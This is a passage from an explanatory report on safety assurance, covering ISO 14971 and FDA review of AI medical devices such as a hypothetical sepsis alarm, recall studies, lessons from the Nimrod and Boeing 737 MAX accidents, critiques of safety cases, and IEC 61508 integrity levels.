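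This separation makes the risk easier to estimate. Suppose 2% of patients develop sepsis, the model misses 20% of them, and staff fail to notice a quarter of those cases in time. The hazardous situation then arises for 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 patients. If the delay kills a tenth of them, the risk is one death per 10,000 patients.

The company compares this estimate with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it has to look for a safer design first, then for protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new risks. For example, suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them with sepsis, it gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Lowering the alarm threshold would detect more cases but also cause more false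 alarms, and staff who already find that about six alarms in seven are false may ignore a device that sounds even more often.

If a risk stays above the criteria and the company has no practicable way to reduce it, ISO 14971 lets the company weigh the risk against the medical benefit. Aviation's target rates don't allow this, but medicine could hardly do without it, because hospitals without the sepsis alarm also miss cases of sepsis.

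Finally, the company judges the overall residual risk of the device, much as UL 4600 recommends for vehicles. Once the device is on sale, the company collects complaints and other information from production and use, and reopens the analysis if it finds a new hazard or a wrong estimate.

### Where ISO 14971 is stricter than the AI RMF

Much of this could come from the AI RMF's Map, Measure and Manage functions. But the acceptance criteria belong in the plan, so the company must set its tolerance before it tests the alarm. The AI RMF would allow it to test first and then choose a tolerance to fit the result.

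The company must also keep a risk management file for each device. The file links every hazard to its analysis, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work, and the judgement on the remaining risk. A company that skips one of these steps does not conform to the standard, whereas a user of the AI RMF can choose which of its subcategories to apply.

The AI RMF and ISO 14971 also differ in what counts as dealing with a risk. Manage 1.3 of the AI RMF lists transferring a risk as one possible response, which could mean buying insurance. Insurance does not count under ISO 14971, because it does not reduce the risk to the patient.

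The biggest difference is that an FDA reviewer who finds a company's risk criteria too lax can refuse its application, while nobody has that power over a company that uses only the AI RMF. The reviewer's power comes from the FDA rather than from ISO 14971, which is voluntary in the United States. But the FDA recognises the standard and expects companies to submit their risk analysis when they apply to sell software like the sepsis alarm.

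### What AAMI 34971 and IEC 62304 add

AAMI 34971 is guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body, published it in 2022. According to *AI in imaging*, the FDA has recognised it as a consensus standard, and Britain's standards body released its own edition in 2023. The guidance notes that manufacturers usually judge risk from experience with a technology, and warns that for AI "that experience is lacking".

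AAMI 34971 keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and describes hazards that engineers might otherwise overlook. Some come from data. If doctors at the hospitals that supplied the training data tended to diagnose sepsis late, the model may learn to sound its alarm late. Others come from bias, poor data security, models that keep changing, and overtrust. If staff trust the model so much that they treat a silent alarm as proof that a patient is well, they might overlook half of the cases the model misses instead of a quarter. The estimated risk would double to one death per 5,000 patients without any change in the model.

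IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains medical software. It has three safety classes, which depend on the harm the software could contribute to after allowing for safeguards outside it:

| Class | Possible harm | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk | Plans, requirements, system tests, control of changes and a process for fixing problems |
| B | Non-serious injury | All of that, plus a documented architecture and tests of the parts and how they fit together |
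| C | Death or serious injury | All of that, plus a detailed design for every unit |

To assign the class, engineers assume that the software will fail. The sepsis alarm would probably be in class C.

Neural networks cause the same trouble under IEC 62304 as under DO-178C, but the standard still works for the ordinary software around the model. It also covers third-party components such as machine learning libraries. The company has to state what it needs from the library and check its published faults. It has to use ISO 14971 and clinical tests to decide whether missing 20% of sepsis cases is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues, who drew on all these standards for their defence framework, complain that people building AI systems often ignore this sort of literature.

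### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). This procedure requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For a novel device of low or moderate risk, the company can submit a De Novo request instead. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

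Some medical software does not need review. Congress has excluded certain programs that give recommendations to doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The sepsis alarm would not qualify if the staff using it could not see why it sounded.

By July 2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,247 entries, 96% of them cleared through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries by September 2026 and that none of the devices used generative AI. The FDA has issued a discussion paper on how it might assess generative devices. The paper's ideas include testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results clinically, according to AuntMinnie's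 *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

Substantial equivalence is a weaker test than it may sound, because the reviewer compares the new device with an older one, which may itself have had little clinical testing. The reviewer can refuse the new device, but the value of that power depends on the evidence a company must provide.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA traditionally approved a fixed version of a device, and required a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety. This suits a scalpel better than a model that should learn from new patients. In aviation, a company has to assure each retrained network before using it, while the AI RMF only recommends that companies plan how to manage change. The FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) falls between these two approaches. The FDA proposed it in 2019, and Congress wrote it into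 law in 2022.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), and keeps these three parts. A plan for the sepsis alarm might look like this.

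| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model once a year on records from more hospitals, to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol: data | Test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and keep their records away from the developers |
| Modification protocol: retraining | Change only the model's weights, not its inputs |
| Modification protocol: performance | Show a significant fall in false alarms, with sensitivity no more than 3 points below the original 80% |
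| Modification protocol: updates | Tell hospitals what has changed, monitor results and be ready to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | Explain how retraining could harm patients and how the tests would reveal it |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects. The company submits the plan with its application, and the FDA can ask for revisions or authorise the alarm without the plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can retrain the model, run the tests and, if the new version passes, release it without asking the FDA again. If a version fails because of the change itself, the company has to record the failure and keep that version off the market.

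The limits can be hard to meet. If the retrained model detects 790 of 1,000 sepsis cases in the test, its sensitivity is 79%, only one percentage point below the original's 80%. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 76.5%, below the 77% limit, so the company cannot release the model. With about 1,600 cases, the same 79% would just pass. These calculations treat the original 80% as exact.

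The FDA also wants companies to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. If companies compared it only with the previous version, a model that lost 3 points at every update could fall from 80% to 65% in five updates and pass each time. Similarly, a company that cites the alarm as the older device in a 510(k) submission must by law compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

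One of the FDA's examples resembles the sepsis alarm. A company retrains software that detects when intensive care patients become unstable. If this reduces false alarms as planned, the company needs no new application. In another version, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new application to advertise this, even though the model has improved, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

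A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA may seize. The company's own plan becomes binding, as an accepted offshore safety case does. The plan can include automatic updates, which the FDA says it will consider, though it suggests setting boundaries on them.

An experiment by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, shows that a plan protects only what it sets limits on. They built software to decide whether each retrained version of a model should go into use, and tested it on a sepsis model with public hospital data. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. When training data from another hospital lowered this to 70.2%, the software sent the new version to clinicians for review. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the data, sensitivity fell to 42.8% and the software rejected the model.

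However, it also approved a version with a sensitivity of 82.4% that wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the original. Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds were only illustrative. A real plan would need a tighter limit on false alarms, and the FDA tells companies to explain how they will check that improving one measure has not made another unacceptably worse.

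### A lung scan program updated under its plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a change plan. The first version used only CT scans. The second added another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and breathing test result.

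Under the plan, neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly clears) could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of those 83 and the old one 34. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points. The update clearly passed, although the results don't establish that the new version is better.

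The limit was loose enough to allow a true loss of nine points, which would have meant missing over a fifth of the cases that the first version detected. The company had also already tested the first version on these 300 patients. None of them were in the training data, but developers can still learn from earlier results what scores well on a test set, and the FDA asks companies to guard against this when they reuse one.

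Few AI devices have such a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). The two studies probably counted devices differently.

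One reason may be that a company has to know, when it applies, what it will later want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of a plan to bring PCCPs into EU device law, points out that makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate this. The sepsis company could plan to retrain its model every year, but not to replace it with a type of model that nobody has invented yet.

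### Recalls and clinical evidence

In a recall, a company corrects a device or takes it off the market because of a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

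Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but large companies may also sell more units and so discover more faults.

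Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is threefold, but it shrinks considerably when Ren and colleagues adjust for other device features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Missing information raised the recall rate by an estimated 39%, but the 95% interval ranges from a 16% decrease to an increase of about 250%, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

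Hardware may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor validation leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor validation on recalls.

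Neither study shows that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls, though it seems likely for some of the diagnostic errors. The studies relied on public summaries, so they may have counted tests as absent that a company had done. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because somebody has to notice the fault first. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of the FDA's adverse event database that found that a gradual decline in a model's accuracy does not count as a reportable event. If the sepsis alarm slowly became less sensitive, each missed patient might look like an ordinary case of late diagnosis.

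### The case for lighter review

Some people think the FDA already has enough power over AI devices, or could use less of it. The recall figures partly support this view, since about 19 in 20 devices had never been recalled. Patients also lose out when review delays a better model or leads a company to keep an old one. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of change plans a "missed opportunity" for this reason.

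The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA can exempt types of Class II device from 510(k) review and had considered doing so for several kinds of AI radiology software. The FDA has since denied a petition to exempt programs that help radiologists find abnormalities. An exempt company would still have to run a quality system and report adverse events, but no reviewer would check its acceptance criteria before the device went on sale. FDA regulation of that type of device would then lose much of what makes it stricter than the AI RMF.

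Lighter review is easiest to defend where a mistake does little harm. One of the FDA's examples is a program that moves X-rays showing a possibly misplaced feeding tube to the front of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every X-ray, so a mistake mainly delays the reading, although a delay can matter. The argument is much weaker for the sepsis alarm, because a patient may go unexamined if it fails to sound.

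Others want more oversight after approval. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data. This could partly answer the objection about delay, because the sepsis alarm could go on sale with modest evidence and the company would have a deadline to show that it worked. But the FDA would have to enforce the deadline even after hospitals came to depend on the alarm.

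## The Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Anyone who judges safety evidence, including the FDA, can only reject a dangerous system if they find out what is wrong with it. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case and an independent adviser when it caught fire in 2006. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019. Engineers had written about both faults before the accidents. The British engineers had listed the Nimrod's as an unresolved hazard, and Boeing's engineers had asked each other about the MAX's.

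### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe in the lower fuselage that was at about 400 degrees, probably because a tank overflowed during refuelling. The crew could not reach that compartment, and it had no fire suppression system.

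The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the loss. In his summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traces the danger to three design changes. The manufacturers fitted the hot pipe around 1969, extended the system around 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling around 1989.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and an MOD project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

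BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some in both groups, including H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

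Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But for much of that time the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF used the fleet more heavily from the late 1990s. The fleet's history of fuel leaks was also a warning, as was a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

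The review also criticised military safety cases in general for being too long and giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote these cases, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the MOD to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, write them in-house, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. A mechanic who knows where the fuel leaks could spot a mistake in a safety case, but probably only if it is short enough to read.

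The MOD accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, including one for an independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Similar complaints had come up years earlier in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, so safety case writers could already have learned from them.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off,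 killing a total of 346 people.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as hazardous at worst, one class below catastrophic, so its engineers did not think the aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic required a second sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says in its *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) that relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement, but a draft FAA review after the first crash found no "noncompliances". The two could disagree because the company's own rating of a failure largely determines which requirements apply to it.

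Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House committee's Democratic staff, describes simulator sessions in 2012 with two Boeing test pilots. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer then asked his colleagues whether they should raise the rating to catastrophic, since some pilots might not react in time, but they did not raise it. Boeing mentioned the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

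The assumption that crews would respond within four seconds had to hold almost every time. If a sensor gave a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, keeping catastrophes to one in a billion hours would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail to respond in time. One of the two test pilots had failed to do so in the simulator. In service, three crews faced the fault and two of them crashed.

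*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, explains part of the difference. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but without the several alarms that a failed sensor also set off at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it could find no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

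### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two activations could now move the stabiliser by 5 degrees, which would have taken more than eight activations under the old limit. Investigators of the Lion Air crash found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

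A change this large should have led the engineers to redo the hazard assessment from the start. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the assessment or the certification documents as MCAS changed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation.

Some engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor's data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it kept operating on both fatal flights. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds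 to respond.

Boeing also argued to regulators that the success of MCAS on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters. But the tanker's good record was evidence for a different design, which used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

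### How Boeing came to review its own work

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of the two main safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated this to Boeing too in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had prepared, approved or received the documents containing the ten-second result.

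Regulators around the world delegate work in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to the practice itself. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may also have had too few specialists, and some Boeing employees acting for the FAA were reportedly under undue pressure.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, as it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the new one without simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove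 MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that it had expanded MCAS, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the change. But telling some people at a regulator does not ensure that whoever judges the hazard assessment knows. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the 737 MAX, none of them about MCAS.

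### The 2020 law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can control an airliner in flight without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and their managers may not interfere with that work. The Act also directed the FAA to require safety management systems from manufacturers and, for significant changes to existing aircraft, assessments that use realistic pilot reaction times.

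The first two of these rules address the MAX's problems most directly. They would have required Boeing to describe MCAS and its failures, and the FAA to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the decision. Neither helps much if a company hides a test result, although hiding one is now riskier.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous results favourably. A reviewer then receives a persuasive document and may struggle to think of what it leaves out. Leveson recommended that engineers assume the system is dangerous and look for ways it could cause an accident, starting early enough to change the design.

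The Nimrod closely fits her description. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, and warned that GSN diagrams, which put the claim "the system is safe" at the top, could be self-fulfilling too. He had seen some that were yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

However, Boeing showed a similar bias without a safety case. Its engineers had a hazard assessment, which is closer to what Leveson recommends, and still explained away the ten-second result. People who want an aircraft to be safe, or need it to be finished, can probably misuse either method. Leveson's argument is stronger as advice about what engineers should ask than as a reason to abandon written safety arguments. A hazard search lists dangers and remedies, but someone still has to explain why the remedies are enough.

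### Defeaters and independent challenge

One reply to Leveson is to make the search for danger part of the safety case. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that engineers list the defeaters, or reasons why a claim may be false, for every part of an argument and try to eliminate them. Engineers then gain confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, so a result that merely agrees with the claim adds little.

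Here are three defeaters for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an unintended MCAS activation within four seconds.

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A test pilot took more than ten seconds |
| Undermining | The evidence | The simulator sessions left out the alarms that a failed sensor sets off |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Airline pilots who have never heard of MCAS may react more slowly than test pilots |

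Boeing had already identified the possibility that a single sensor could fail. In an assurance case that tracks defeaters, or reasons a safety claim might be false, this one would have stayed open until someone produced evidence against it. Adding a second sensor would have been an obvious way to resolve it. Engineers can measure progress by counting the defeaters they have eliminated, but the count can be misleading because a team that identifies only three easy ones can quickly eliminate them all.

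The Nimrod accident shows a bigger limit: a list of doubts is only useful if someone who reads it can refuse to sign the safety case. H73 was in effect a defeater, since BAE had written it down and marked it as open, but the safety case failed because people signed it anyway.

Independent reviewers are meant to test the assumptions behind a safety assessment. QinetiQ was formally independent and could have withheld its signature, but it did not read the material it was meant to review. Boeing's representatives were much better informed, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were judging. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers have a safety team separate from the designers, with authority to influence the design. This would help, but a safety team inside Boeing would still have faced pressure to avoid simulator training, so someone outside the company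 also needs to test the most important assumptions.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to this kind of criticism. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) describes three perspectives for judging an assurance case. The positive perspective covers whether the argument is logically sound and how strongly the evidence supports it. The negative perspective covers defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and how the team dealt with them. The third covers residual doubts, which the team cannot remove and must knowingly accept and record. The goal is a case that no credible new information would overturn.

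To judge evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. One of these compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

A score of zero means that the evidence does not help to decide between the hypotheses. The score is useful for testing the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Suppose a sound fleet would certainly fly for 30 years without this kind of fire, and a faulty fleet would have one such fire every 50 years on average. The faulty fleet would still have a 55% chance of 30 clean years (e^−0.6), so the clean record is only 1.8 times as likely for a sound fleet as for a faulty one. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 65% confident that the fleet was sound, which is far too little to justify skipping the hazard analysis.

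Real cases rarely have such convenient numbers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined methods that calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their inventors usually supported them with only a worked example, not an experiment or historical study. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid some of these problems by requiring a sound argument before anyone calculates a probability. But engineers still have to estimate the probabilities, and a team that believes its aircraft is safe will tend to choose favourable estimates.

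### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson also complained that advocates of safety cases had offered opinions but very little evidence that safety cases work. Researchers have still not fully addressed this criticism.

| Research | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HSE (1995) | Survey of companies and comparison of their own risk estimates | Estimated risk fell substantially, but other changes happened at the same time |
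| Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) | Close reading of real safety arguments | Faulty reasoning, including conclusions that the evidence did not support |
| Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017) | Review of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners | Seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against |

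None of these compares accident rates between similar systems with and without safety cases. The first comes closest, but it had no control group. The second shows that safety cases can contain bad arguments, but so can documents whose arguments are implicit. Interviews can show how safety cases change engineers' work, as when Wilkinson's oil company found pipework without shutdown valves. However, interviewees may overrate a method they have used for years.

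A proper comparison of accident rates would require a very large number of flights. Researchers would need about 70 accidents across two equal groups of flights, one with safety cases and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that safety cases halve the number of accidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the rate of fatal airliner crashes at one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At one crash per 3 million flights, each group would need nearly 140 million flights, or several years of the world's airline traffic.

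A smaller experiment would be feasible. Researchers could hide known hazards in the design of an imaginary aircraft, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to search for hazards, and count what each team found. This would test Leveson's claim about confirmation bias fairly directly, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have published a large experiment of this kind. Until someone does, the argument for safety cases will rest mostly on experience and on the plausible idea that people find more mistakes in reasoning they can see.

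### Would the AI RMF have helped?

Neither aircraft's fault involved AI, so any claim about what organisations would have done with a framework like NIST's is an inference. But many of the causes were organisational, and the AI RMF's Govern function deals with how organisations manage risk. Govern 2.1 calls for clear roles and lines of communication, Govern 4.1 for "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", and Govern 5.1 for feedback from people outside the team that built the system. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to go further by creating senior safety posts and rewarding persistent critics, whom they call "curmudgeons".

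The AI RMF would probably not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. The MOD project team already had a safety management plan and did not follow it. The MOD was cutting costs and reorganising, and the team had given the job to a fairly junior person, so a voluntary framework would have been easy to neglect too. The most useful part might have been the advice to consult users, since the air and ground crews knew the aircraft far better than the people who wrote its safety case. Under Manage 1.4, BAE should also have listed the unmitigated risks for its customer, but it deliberately withheld that information in 2004 and might have done so even with the framework in place.

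The Boeing case is slightly harder to judge. An engineer following the AI RMF would have had several reasons to look at MCAS again after March 2016, including Map 3.4, which covers whether operators are proficient with a system. If Boeing had taken Map 3.4 seriously, it might have tested ordinary airline pilots with all the alarms sounding, and would then probably have dropped the four-second assumption. But the AI RMF would have allowed Boeing to rate MCAS as a minor addition and put little effort into it. An internal reviewer would have satisfied Measure 1.3, and Boeing already had several who had seen the ten-second result.

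The AI RMF would most likely not have changed either outcome unless the people in charge already wanted to hear bad news. Its guidance that executives should encourage criticism is still useful, because DO-178C and similar technical standards barely cover this. But Boeing's engineers did raise criticisms, and their colleagues persuaded them to drop them. An outside reviewer who knew about the ten-second result and could withhold the certificate would have been much harder to persuade.

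## Industrial safety standards and NIST's critical infrastructure profile

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS when it malfunctioned. In a power station or chemical plant, engineers usually give that job to a separate device much simpler than the system it guards. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such devices, suggests a way to use a neural network in a dangerous machine without proving much about the network. NIST is planning an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, and its first outline contains some of the same ideas.

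### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular dangerous event threatens. For example, it might close the steam valve if a turbine spins too fast. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024), a safety function in a process plant usually has three parts: sensors, a controller that applies the rule, and a device, such as a valve, that carries it out.

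IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of acceptable failure rates. The bands depend on how often the safety function has to act. Yokogawa's *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System* puts the dividing line at about once a year and says the shutdown systems of industrial plants act less often than that.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
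|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two columns agree for a function that has to act about once a year, since a year has nearly 10,000 hours.

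IEC 61508 also separates safety functions from ordinary control. A turbine's normal controller can stay outside the standard if it is independent of the safety functions. The company must then support the failure rate it claims for the controller with data, and the claimed rate cannot be lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The company can therefore put almost anything in the controller, including a neural network, if the safety functions can handle a dangerous failure every decade or so.

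### AI inside a safety function

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, discourages using AI to correct faults. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the entry more broadly, saying that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. A company can still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. But to use a neural network in a SIL 3 function, it would also have to meet the rest of the software requirements, which would raise much the same problems as DO-178C does.

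The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts a new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027. The draft sorts software into three technology classes taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known methods would do so. One product can contain more than one class. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

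TR 5469 also sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. The turbine examples here are invented.

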